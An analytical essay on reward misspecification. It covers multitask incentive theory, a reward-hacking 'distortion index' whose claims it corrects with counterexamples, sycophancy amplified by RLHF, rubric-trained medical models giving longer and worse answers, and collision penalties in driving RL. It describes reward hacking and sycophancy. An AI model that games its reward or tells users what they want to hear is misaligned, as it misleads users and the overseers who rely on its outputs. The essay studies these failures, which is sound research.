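Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that it can be best to pay no bonus, even for something that is easy to measure. In one of their examples, a building contractor willingly does a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between finishing on time, which the client can measure, and taking care, which the client can't. On a fixed wage, the contractor divides the work as the client asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the contractor to put all the effort into that and none into care. The direction of the change is therefore easy to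 predict, but its size hardly depends on the size of the bonus.

In 1992 the economist George Baker modelled a worker whose measured performance is an imperfect guide to the value of the work. The worker misallocates effort between circumstances rather than between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model covers this case if we treat work in each circumstance as a separate task.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, applied the idea to AI. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot's reward includes only some of them. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its reward.

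Their example is a content platform that values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and its algorithm optimises only the first two. It may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, a total of 20. If no level can go below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of about 14.1. We can therefore predict from the start that diversity and well-being will end up lower, but whether the platform is better or worse overall depends on how far the optimisation has gone.

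### The distortion index

This robot cares only about its reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an agent that also gives some weight to what its designer wants. The true weight of quality i is wᵢ, and its weight in the evaluation is rᵢ. If a share s of the agent's objective comes from the evaluation and the rest from the true goal, its effective weights are

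vᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s) wᵢ for a measured quality

vᵢ = (1 − s) wᵢ for an unmeasured quality

The agent divides a budget B among the qualities to maximise the sum of vᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), where gᵢ(eᵢ) is the amount of quality i that effort eᵢ produces. Each gᵢ rises with effort but has diminishing returns. The distortion index is

Dᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ

Every unmeasured quality has an index of 1 − s. Measured qualities have a higher one because rᵢ is positive.

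Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities lose effort. Suppose for simplicity that every quality gets some effort. At the optimum, one more unit of effort must add the same reward wherever the agent spends it, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving effort. This common value is the budget multiplier. Let it be μ under the true weights and μ′ under the effective weights, so that

wᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ and vᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ′) = μ′

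where eᵢ and eᵢ′ are the efforts in the two cases and gᵢ′ is the slope of gᵢ. Now suppose that an unmeasured quality kept all its effort or gained some. Diminishing returns mean that its slope is no higher than before, so μ′/vᵢ ≤ μ/wᵢ, or μ′ ≤ (1 − s)μ. Since every measured quality has an index above 1 − s, its slope must have fallen, which means that it gained effort. The other unmeasured qualities have the same index, so they lost none. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

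This proof works without a lattice, provided the agent produces each quality separately, so that effort on one doesn't affect the others.

### Correcting the index

Wang and Huang also claim that, when all qualities have the same returns to effort, a measured quality gains effort exactly when its evaluation weight is higher than its true weight, that is, when its index is above 1. This is false, as shown by an example with three qualities, a budget of 3, returns of 2√e and s = 0.5. The true weights are all 1, so each index equals the effective weight.

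| Quality | Evaluation weight | Index | Effort under true weights | Effort under effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.53 |
| Third | unmeasured | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

The evaluation overweights the first quality, but it loses 60% of its effort because the evaluation overweights the second far more.

The correct test follows from the two equations for the multipliers. Quality i gains effort exactly when its slope falls, which means that μ′/vᵢ < μ/wᵢ. Rearranging gives

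Dᵢ > μ′/μ

We have to compare the index with the ratio of the multipliers, μ′/μ, rather than with 1. With returns of 2√e, the slope is 1/√e and the best effort is (vᵢ/μ′)². The efforts must add up to 3, so μ′ = √((1.2² + 3² + 0.5²)/3) ≈ 1.89. Since μ = 1, the ratio is also about 1.89. The first quality's index of 1.2 is below this ratio, so it loses effort. This test doesn't require all qualities to have the same returns.

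A quality can also gain effort when the evaluation underweights it. If the evaluation weights the first quality at 0.8 and the other two at 0, the indices are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and effort on the first quality rises from 1 to about 1.85.

To calculate the ratio of the multipliers, a designer needs to know the returns to effort, which are hard to know before training. But the ratio always lies between the lowest and highest indices, because otherwise every quality would gain effort or every quality would lose it. So unless all the indices are equal, the quality with the highest index gains effort and the one with the lowest loses it. More generally, if we list the qualities from the highest index to the lowest, the total effort on the first few never falls. In the table, effort on the top quality rises from 1 to 2.53, and total effort on the top two rises from 2 to 2.93.

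These running totals also restore the lattice structure, because taking the larger of two allocations' totals at each position, or the smaller at each position, gives another set of totals that fits the budget. With three qualities, diminishing returns make the objective supermodular in the totals, and Topkis's theorem gives the same prediction.

Wang and Huang also claim that a quality with a higher index gets more effort than one with a lower index. Their proof treats the true weights as equal, but their stated conditions don't include this. Suppose the true weights are 4 for an unmeasured quality and 1 for a measured one, with an evaluation weight of 1 and s = 0.5. The indices are 0.5 and 1, but the effective weights are 2 and 1. With returns of 2√e and a budget of 5, the unmeasured quality gets 4 units of effort and the measured one gets 1, despite its higher index. When all qualities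 have the same returns, those with higher effective weights get more effort, and the index is guaranteed to give the same ranking only if the true weights are equal.

The paper goes on to argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents receive more tools, but in this model the harm need not grow. Each tool can interact with every other, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and the share that designers can measure may well fall towards zero. The loss can fall as that share does. Suppose all true weights are 1, returns are 2√e, s = 0.5 and the evaluation gives each measured quality its true weight. The agent then loses 5.7% of the true reward if the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, 3.5% if it covers a tenth and 0.5% if it covers a hundredth. When the evaluation covers very few qualities, nearly all of them have the same index,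 so the agent divides its effort nearly as it should.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a "distortion index" that cites Wang and Huang but uses a different formula. The user lists the qualities that matter and labels each test with the qualities it targets. A quality's index is 1 minus the ratio of its coverage to that of the best-covered quality, so a high score means neglect, the reverse of Wang and Huang's index. The index can find qualities that the evaluation leaves out, which are the ones the theory is right about. But it can't show that an evaluation overweights a quality, because the formula doesn't include the qualities' true weights.

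### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. To explain it, Wang and Huang suppose that the people who rate a model's answers have trouble telling correct but uncomfortable answers from wrong but pleasing ones. The reward then overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy. If these are the only two qualities, satisfaction has the higher index and must gain effort. If the reward overweights a third quality even more, such as confident style, satisfaction could lose effort.

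*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a test for predicting the direction of drift without a list of qualities or their true weights. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. The paper shows that the direction depends on the covariance, across the model's answers before this training, between the reward and agreement with the user's stated belief. If a fraction p of the answers agree and earn Δ more on average than the rest, the covariance is p(1 − p)Δ, so agreement starts to rise if Δ is positive. In computational experiments, such gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration.

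This predicts the first effect of training, which may not last. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user earns 1 point, while one in ten of the other answers earns 3 and the rest earn 0. Agreeing answers earn more on average, so a little training makes the model more sycophantic. If training continues until the model gives only the highest-scoring answers, it stops agreeing.

### Excess length

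Wang and Huang's other example is length. If longer answers score higher but the designer values concise ones, we should expect the model to write too much. The clearest recent evidence comes from training on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that another model uses to grade each answer. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria the answer meets.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's answers became four times as long when researchers trained it in this way to give medical advice. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, its score on criteria written for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that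 case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

Effort seems to have shifted from unmeasured qualities to measured ones, but the model wrote four times as much, so it wasn't keeping to a fixed budget of words. If words were the scarce resource and the weights had stayed the same, Quah's theorem would predict, under his conditions, that a larger budget causes no loss of quality. Length itself wasn't the main cause of the harm either, since cutting the answers by 42% didn't change their score on the physicians' criteria. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction but doesn't show what the qualities were competing for.

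The researchers also measured the incentives directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed, in points. They did this for the weighted sum and for two alternatives that give credit only if the answer meets every criterion in a group. One alternative keeps the original wording, and the other rewrites each group and adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit.

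| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about 1 point, so deleting the key advice lowered the weighted sum by almost nothing. An answer that omitted the advice and named an extra item scored higher. This test comes close to measuring the evaluation weights in Wang and Huang's model, and its result matches what the trained model learned. But it is weaker evidence than a true forecast because the researchers chose edits that resembled the behaviour of trained models.

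The difficulty of each criterion matters as well as its weight. Meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount of reward to the weighted sum, however hard it is to meet. Reminding someone to drink water is easy for a language model, while deciding whether they need an ambulance takes clinical reasoning. An agent with limited effort can therefore neglect the harder criterion even if both have the same weight.

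Grouping the criteria changes this incentive. If an answer meets the other two criteria in a group of three with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, meeting the third earns only 45% of the group's weight on average. Meeting a criterion earns more when the answer is more likely to meet the others. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The version with failure clauses raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

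A mistaken grader could produce similar results, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a more accurate grader does not solve the problem. They trained models with a grader that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92% of criteria. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had improved completeness, which rubrics mostly reward, but reduced factual correctness, conciseness and relevance.

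Training does not always make answers longer. In the rubric training that *Autorubric* (2026) describes, length rose and fell without a steady trend. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then fell to 0.698, so by the end the model was moving away from the best policy for its own reward. The theorems compare best policies and cannot be used to predict changes during a training run like this one.

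Most of these experiments have a similar problem with their baseline. The theory compares an agent trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward, while the experiments usually compare a trained model with an untrained one. An untrained model may do so badly that even training on a flawed reward improves qualities the reward doesn't measure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but in creative and other writing they preferred the trained model almost every time.

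### When measured effort helps an unmeasured quality

Effort on one quality often improves another. For example, more careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, even if the reward measures only accuracy. Wang and Huang say that these spillovers reduce the neglect of unmeasured qualities but usually don't eliminate it.

A short derivation, which is not from their paper, gives a more exact answer for one case. Suppose the evaluation gets the relative weights of the measured qualities right, so that rᵢ = kwᵢ for some positive k. Dividing the agent's objective by 1 − s then gives the true reward plus a positive multiple of its measured part. By the result for any fully optimised proxy, the agent gets at least as much of the measured part as an agent trained on the true reward. It can't get more true reward overall, so it can't get more of the unmeasured part. This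 holds even with spillovers, because the derivation doesn't depend on how effort produces quality.

An unmeasured quality can benefit if the relative weights are wrong. Suppose reasoning improves accuracy and coherence equally, while formatting takes separate effort. All three qualities have true weights of 1, but the evaluation measures only accuracy and formatting. With returns of 2√e for effort e, a budget of 5 and s = 0.5, the ideal agent puts 4 units of effort into reasoning. If the evaluation weights for accuracy and formatting are both 1, reasoning gets about 3.46 units, so coherence is lower than under the true reward. If the weight for accuracy is 5 instead, reasoning gets about 4.62 units and coherence is higher.

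Spillovers also affect how strongly a designer should reward the measured quality. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teaching, with a perfectly accurate test, the best bonus for tested skills is their value minus the value of the other teaching they displace. Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth 2 and an extra hour on creative thinking is worth 3. If each extra hour on tested skills displaces half an hour of creative work, the best bonus is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If it instead makes creative teaching easier and leads the teacher to do half an hour more, the best bonus is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, which is more than the tested skills alone are worth.

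## A car whose collision penalty is set too low

A car that learns to drive from reward must weigh progress against the risk of a crash. If the designer sets the collision penalty too low, we expect more collisions, and in one sense this prediction holds in every MDP. Here, one policy is safer than another if its expected number of collisions is lower. Whether speed causes collisions remains an open question, because slow driving isn't safer by definition.

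### Crashing or staying parked

In their review of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues also measured how much risk the rewards allow. They studied ten reward functions in detail, all published between 2017 and 2020. For the nine whose necessary returns they could estimate, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but the car that crashed scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions.

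One of the seven reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and gave 1 point per metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, a car that crashed halfway along a 1 km route earned 501 points, while a parked car earned 0. The crash reduced the car's score by only about 2 points. Another was for a racing video game, which they say should not have to meet real-world safety standards.

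For the other two rewards, they calculated how reliable a car must be before driving scores higher than parking. If G is the return of a trip and p is the chance that the car arrives safely, driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

The threshold between a safe bet and a risky bet applies here too, with parking as the safe action. One of the two rewards, for turning at intersections, adds 1 point for getting through and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each time step. A successful turn is worth 0.8, a crash −10.1 and staying parked −1, so driving and parking score equally when the probability of success, p, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. The car can crash once for every five successful turns before parking becomes better. Each turn is about 20 metres long and a crash happens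 halfway, so this is one collision per 110 metres.

The strictest reward came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, with an indifference point of one collision per 1.02 km. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the terms add up to about −2,342, which gives 1.02 km.) Knox and colleagues estimate that a car at this indifference point would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, so none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager. The comparison is rough, since they estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the usual rate for that age by 37 to allow for alcohol.

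The indifference point depends on the time limit as well as the collision penalty. LeTS-Drive's reward deducts 0.1 points for each time step, so a car that stays parked for the full two minutes loses 120 points. With a one-minute limit and the same collision penalty, it would lose only 60, and the indifference point would rise to about 3.2 km per collision.

A simpler reward makes the car's tolerance for collisions easier to see. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses w points per collision and earns nothing while parked. If it drives K kilometres and has C collisions, it earns K − wC, which is better than parking only if K/C is greater than w. So w is the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and parking score the same. Matching the drunk teenager would take a penalty of about 2,000 points, or 2 million if the car earned a point per metre as in the CARLA reward. *A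 Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) criticises collision penalties set by hand as hard to interpret because their effect depends on the size of the other rewards. Dividing the penalty by the reward per kilometre solves part of this problem.

### Newer rewards

No one seems to have repeated the audit on newer rewards, but the same arithmetic often gives similar results. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for each collision, and can continue after a crash. A car that crashes once on the way to its goal therefore earns 0.25 points more than one that never moves.

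The reward in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision. If we count only these terms and assume a collision ends the trip, driving earns more than parking unless the car crashes on more than two-thirds of its trips. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On the same assumptions, the limits are crash rates of 71% for vehicles and 62.5% for pedestrians and cyclists. The smaller terms for speed and progress would change these figures, and a training method that limits collisions separately can require more care than the reward alone.

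Some designers choose much larger penalties. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a collision penalty such as −3000, although clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would remove most of the benefit.

A car with a low collision penalty doesn't necessarily crash often. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, with the other moving cars following the same learned policy. A car earned 0.25 points for each waypoint, about every five seconds. At 10 metres per second, the largest collision penalty was 2 points, as much as the car earned from eight waypoints, or about 400 metres of driving. They took most of the reward from an earlier system, Gigaflow, whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between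 incidents. If Gigaflow's penalties were of a similar size, its cars drove millions of times farther between incidents than the indifference point of about 400 metres per collision.

This is probably because a car can usually avoid a crash by slowing down for a few seconds, which is worth doing even if the penalty is small. The indifference point matters when the only way to avoid the risk is not to drive, as in a snowstorm.

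### Why a heavier penalty can't cause more collisions

Let C(π) be the expected discounted number of collisions under policy π, and let F(π) be the expected discounted total of all other rewards. With a penalty of w per collision, the agent maximises F − wC. Let π be optimal for w, and let π′ be optimal for the intended, higher penalty w′. Using w instead of w′ adds w′ − w points for every collision. Adding the two optimality inequalities gives C(π) ≥ C(π′), so a car trained with too low a penalty has at least as many expected collisions as one trained with the intended penalty. Raising the penalty also can't increase F. More generally, raising the weight of any term added to the reward can't lower that term's expected discounted total under the optimal policy.

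Beutler and Ross (1985) proved this law for long-run averages instead of discounted totals in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. To maximise a reward while keeping a second quantity below some limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces the limit with a penalty per unit of that quantity. Everett (1963) had already pointed out in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* that such multipliers work for any real-valued objective "over any set whatever". The optimality inequalities don't restrict the set of policies either, so a policy can be a table of actions or a neural network.

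We don't need a lattice, even though a driving policy has many parts that can conflict, because we can group the policies by their expected number of collisions and keep only those with the highest F in each group. The agent then makes a single ordered choice, the expected number of collisions, and it gains more from each reduction in that number as w rises, which is the increasing-differences condition. Conflicts between steering and braking affect only F.

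As the penalty rises, the number of collisions usually falls in steps. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024), which is about when sensors should transmit data, proves this for the cost in its model. Between steps, changing the penalty has no effect. At a step, two policies score equally well, and a designer who wants a number of collisions between those of the two policies has to make the agent choose between them at random. Beutler and Ross proved that, under their assumptions, meeting a limit on cost never requires mixing more than two policies.

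Sisask and colleagues' experiment is a rough test of the law. They gave each simulated car randomly chosen penalty weights and gave the policy those weights as input, so a single training run shows how behaviour varies with the penalty. Cars with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but the rate was flat for weights above 0.25. Pairs of cars whose collision weights were both below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs but had 8% of the collisions.

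These results are in the predicted direction, but two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. A crash ended a car's trip only if the car's weight was at least 0.5, which gave those cars an extra reason to avoid crashing. The law also compares policies for one car in unchanging traffic, while in self-play the other cars learn too. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were in about 19% of pairs but about 49% of collisions, and the other car's weight made little difference, so a careful car can still get hit by a careless one.

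### Which collisions count

The law applies to the total collision penalty before it is multiplied by the weight, so raising the weight could still increase the number of collisions. In Sisask and colleagues' reward, the penalty for a crash is the weight multiplied by 1 + 0.1v, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. A crash at 20 metres per second therefore adds 3 to the total, and a crash at 2.5 metres per second adds 1.25. A heavier weight could lead the car to have two slow crashes, which add 2.5, instead of one fast one. The number of collisions would double, although the harm would probably fall. If every crash had the same penalty, a heavier weight could instead replace two slow crashes with one fast one.

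*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports such a difference in severity between two driving systems, whose average collision speeds were 5.27 and 1.95 metres per second. For cars of equal mass, a collision at the higher speed involves about seven times as much energy. The system with the faster collisions also did better in the hardest tests, a result the paper attributes to a less safe driving style.

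Discounting also makes later crashes count for less. With time steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, which are common settings, a crash ten seconds from now counts as 0.37 of an immediate one. Two such crashes count as 0.73, so a heavier penalty could lead a car to avoid one crash now and have two later. Even when the total falls, collisions can become more common at a particular junction.

Sometimes the reward doesn't penalise a harm at all. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. They inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that in about 16% of them the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. A heavier penalty can't increase the expected discounted number of stop lines crossed on red, but it gives a car that would have crossed one a stronger incentive to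 use the oncoming lane instead.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by factors for speed, lane position and other qualities, most of which range from 0.1 to 1, rather than adding a term for each. Lane position has no total of its own to weight more heavily, so the law doesn't cover changes to its factor. The law does cover the crash penalty, because a crash or a serious departure from the road replaces the return for a 3.2-second segment with −5. Changing this to −10 deducts 5 more points each time, just as a heavier weight would.

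### Fewer collisions in total, more per kilometre

Safety statistics for cars often give collisions per kilometre instead of a total. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, can't stay parked and has two policies to choose from.

| Policy | Distance | Expected collisions | Collisions per km | Return at w = 100 | Return at w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long trips | 100 km | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | −100 |
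| Short trips | 10 km | 0.5 | 0.05 | −40 | −90 |

The two returns, 100 − w and 10 − 0.5w, are equal when w is 180. Raising the penalty past 180 halves the total number of collisions, which is consistent with the law, but makes collisions five times as frequent per kilometre. Whether this makes the roads safer depends on who, if anyone, drives the 90 km that the car no longer covers. If another car drives them at the old rate of 0.01 collisions per kilometre, the two cars have 1.4 expected collisions between them, up from 1.

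This reversal can't happen if the car can park and earn 0. In the example, long trips are better than parking until w reaches 100, and above that parking is better than either policy, so the car never chooses short trips. The result holds generally for a reward of K − wC, and although none of the works cited here states it, the proof is short. Let a and a′ be the kilometres per collision under the best policies for w and a higher penalty w′, and suppose that both policies have some collisions. At the higher penalty, their returns are

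C(a − w′) and C′(a′ − w′)

The second return is at least as high as the first, because the second policy is optimal at w′. It is also at least 0, since the car could have parked. If a were greater than a′, the first return would be higher than the second, because C is at least as large as C′ by the law. That is a contradiction, so a heavier penalty can't reduce the distance per collision.

Designers often remove this protection by penalising cars for standing still. For example, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision. In the example above, if the car lost 90 points for parking, short trips would be the best choice for any w between 180 and 200.

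### Paying too much for speed

A designer can also set the collision penalty correctly but give speed too much weight. If the reward has no other terms, this is the same mistake as setting the penalty too low. Doubling the weight on speed has the same effect on the best policy as halving the collision penalty, because the two resulting rewards differ only in scale. So when there are no other terms, giving speed too much weight can't reduce collisions.

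When the reward has a third term, a larger speed bonus can lead to safer behaviour. In the town with the school and the footbridge, a bigger bonus for minutes saved led the robot to take the safer route because the bonus made up for the extra battery charge. Most of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had three to five terms. The law guarantees only that the expected discounted total of the speed term doesn't fall. To predict more collisions, the designer also needs to know that, among the policies that could become optimal, those with a higher speed total have at least as many collisions.

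Changing the collision penalty in a simulator can help settle this. Suppose only two policies are close to optimal. If the faster policy also has more collisions, a heavier collision penalty can only move the car towards the slower policy, and a bigger speed bonus can only move it towards the faster one. If the faster policy has fewer collisions, both changes favour it. So if a small increase in the collision penalty makes the car slower, a speed bonus set slightly too high should cause more collisions, if it changes anything. This follows from the same inequalities as the law, but it may not hold for large changes, which could make other policies optimal.

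The same caution applies to terms that designers add for safety. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists speed penalties among the terms meant to improve safety and cites more than a dozen papers that use them. A heavier speed penalty can't increase the total amount of penalised speeding, but it could increase collisions if slow cars have trouble merging into fast traffic. The review also describes a small bonus for each time step without a collision. A car can collect that bonus while parked, so increasing it may produce a car that avoids crashes mainly by not moving.

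### A learner that never leaves the kerb

A common argument for low penalties is that high ones stop a car from learning to drive. Suppose a beginner crashes every half kilometre. With 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of 2,000, it loses about 2,000 points for every half point it earns, so the best policy it has found is to stay parked. It then gets no practice and never finds out that a good driver could earn points. Language models that stop answering questions after heavy penalties for mistakes can get stuck in much the same way.

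Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think the penalty should stay low permanently. Designers could instead begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that they raise to the intended value as the car improves. In the example, a penalty of 0.3 would make driving worthwhile for the beginner, and the designer could raise it whenever the car managed more kilometres per collision. Unlike potential-based shaping, raising the penalty gradually changes the best policy while the penalty is low, but the error is gone by the end of training. Knox and colleagues also point out that a learner's driving skill affects the right penalty for training it, but not the true value of avoiding a collision.

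I find this reply convincing as an account of what the reward should be, but the paper only proposes it and leaves others to show that it works in practice. All eight research teams that described their design process for the paper had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. A team that works this way may keep a low penalty simply because the car learned to move.

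Methods that adjust the penalty automatically often do the opposite of what Knox and colleagues suggest. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes raising the penalty when the total cost approaches a limit and lowering it when the cost is well below the limit. A beginner that crashes often would therefore get a heavier penalty, not a lighter one. According to the paper, large penalties can destabilise learning by causing aggressive policy updates. It therefore divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, which makes the updates smaller without changing the best policy.

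Heavy penalties can also reduce task performance. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 in several simulated environments to find the largest one up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned without a penalty. In CarGoal, a navigation task, even the smallest penalty reduced the return to 75% or less.

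When the penalty rises, even the best policy collects no more of the other rewards than before, so a lower return doesn't prove that the agent is stuck. To find out whether a parked car has failed to learn, the designer can take a policy known to drive well and score it under the same reward. If it scores higher than the parked car, training has failed, and raising the penalty gradually may help. If it scores lower, training could still have missed an even better driving policy, but the designer has no evidence yet that parking is the wrong answer.

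## An agent whose early choices decide which later rewards it can reach

A heavier collision penalty can't raise a car's expected total number of collisions, but it can make the car less careful at a particular junction. Designers often care about particular decisions, especially early ones that a robot can't undo. These decisions are harder to predict than totals because a reward error changes both the immediate reward for an action and the rewards the agent can get afterwards.

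### The two effects of an error

When an agent trains on the proxy r + εg, the value of taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + εg(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action there. This is a form of the Bellman equation, the standard tool for solving MDPs. The error has an immediate effect through the term εg(s, a) and a continuation effect through V(s′), because the proxy reward includes εg in every later state too.

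The advantage of a risky action a′ over a safe action a is therefore

[r(s, a′) − r(s, a)] + ε[g(s, a′) − g(s, a)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a′) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

If the agent makes a single choice, the last part is missing, and the designer only has to check that g is higher for the riskier action. If the agent also makes later choices, a bonus raises V in the states where the agent can collect it. When the risky action makes the agent less likely to reach those states, the two effects oppose each other.

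As long as the best later actions stay the same, a small increase in ε raises Q(s, a) in proportion to the discounted total of g that the agent expects to collect from a onwards. A small increase in the error therefore favours the action that leads to the larger total of g, even if another action has a larger immediate g.

### A bonus for risk that makes the first choice safer

In an invented example, a delivery robot starts its day by crossing a flooded street. If it crosses carefully, it loses 1 point but always gets across. If it crosses fast, it loses no points, but 20% of the time the crossing ends its day. Once across, it makes ten deliveries. Each one earns 0.4 points by a safe route or 0.3 by a risky route, where the robot might flatten some flowers but can't break down. The designer ranks the careful crossing and the safe route as the safer actions.

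By mistake, the proxy adds a bonus of δ for crossing fast and for every delivery by the risky route. With no discounting, the ten deliveries are worth

V = 10 × max(0.4, 0.3 + δ)

Crossing carefully is worth −1 + V and crossing fast is worth δ + 0.8V, so the advantage of crossing fast is 1 + δ − 0.2V. When δ is below 0.1, the robot delivers by the safe route, so V is 4 and the advantage is 0.2 + δ. When δ is above 0.1, it delivers by the risky route, so V is 3 + 10δ and the advantage is 0.4 − δ. Crossing fast is therefore better until δ reaches 0.4, above which crossing carefully is better.

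| δ | Careful crossing | Fast crossing | Best | Chance of getting across | Expected risky actions | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.2 | fast | 80% | 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5.1 | fast | 80% | 9 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.9 | careful | 100% | 10 | 2 |

This violates single crossing, because the fast crossing is better at δ = 0.3 and worse at δ = 0.5. The bonus makes the first choice safer, even though it rewards only risk, because crossing fast earns one bonus but gives up a 20% chance of ten more, or two on average. With five deliveries or fewer, the robot would give up at most one bonus on average, so the bonus could never make it switch to the careful crossing.

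The expected number of risky actions still rises from 1 to 9 to 10, as the law about totals requires. So testing the robot only at the flooded street would suggest that the bonus had made it more careful, while counting flattened flowers would suggest the opposite. The true reward falls throughout, even though the robot is more likely to survive.

### A grid where every step costs something

*Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the best-known example of a reward that changes how much risk an agent takes. A robot moves around a grid of four columns and three rows, starting in the bottom left corner, (1,1). A wall blocks (2,2). The run ends when the robot reaches (4,3), which gives a reward of +1, or (4,2), just below it, which gives −1. The robot receives the same reward, R, for each step it spends in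 any other square. Each move has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction and a 10% chance of going to each side, at right angles to it. A robot that hits a wall stays where it is.

If R is negative but very close to zero, the robot takes no risks. In (3,2), beside the −1 exit, it keeps driving into the wall on the opposite side until it slips up or down. At R = −0.04, the book's main example, it accepts a small risk in that square but still takes the long way round from (3,1). At −0.2, it takes the shortcut past the −1 exit. At −2, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the −1 exit. If R is positive, it never leaves.

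The book says that the shortcut policy applies when R is between −0.4278 and −0.0850, and that the robot rushes to the nearest exit when R is below −1.6284. Two of these numbers are slightly off. Solving the Bellman equation exactly, without discounting, gives −0.4526 instead of −0.4278 and −1.6497 instead of −1.6284. The exact solution has nine policies for negative R and one for positive R, which matches the book's total of ten. The table has fewer rows because some policies differ only in the robot's moves on squares it can't reach from the start.

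| Reward per step, R | Chance of ending at −1 | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0274 to 0 | 0% | 7.7 |
| −0.0850 to −0.0274 | 1.4% | 6.7 |
| −0.4526 to −0.0850 | 2.7% | 6.4 |
| −0.7311 to −0.4526 | 3.6% | 6.3 |
| −1.5643 to −0.7311 | 18.9% | 5.9 |
| −1.6497 to −1.5643 | 79.4% | 5.1 |
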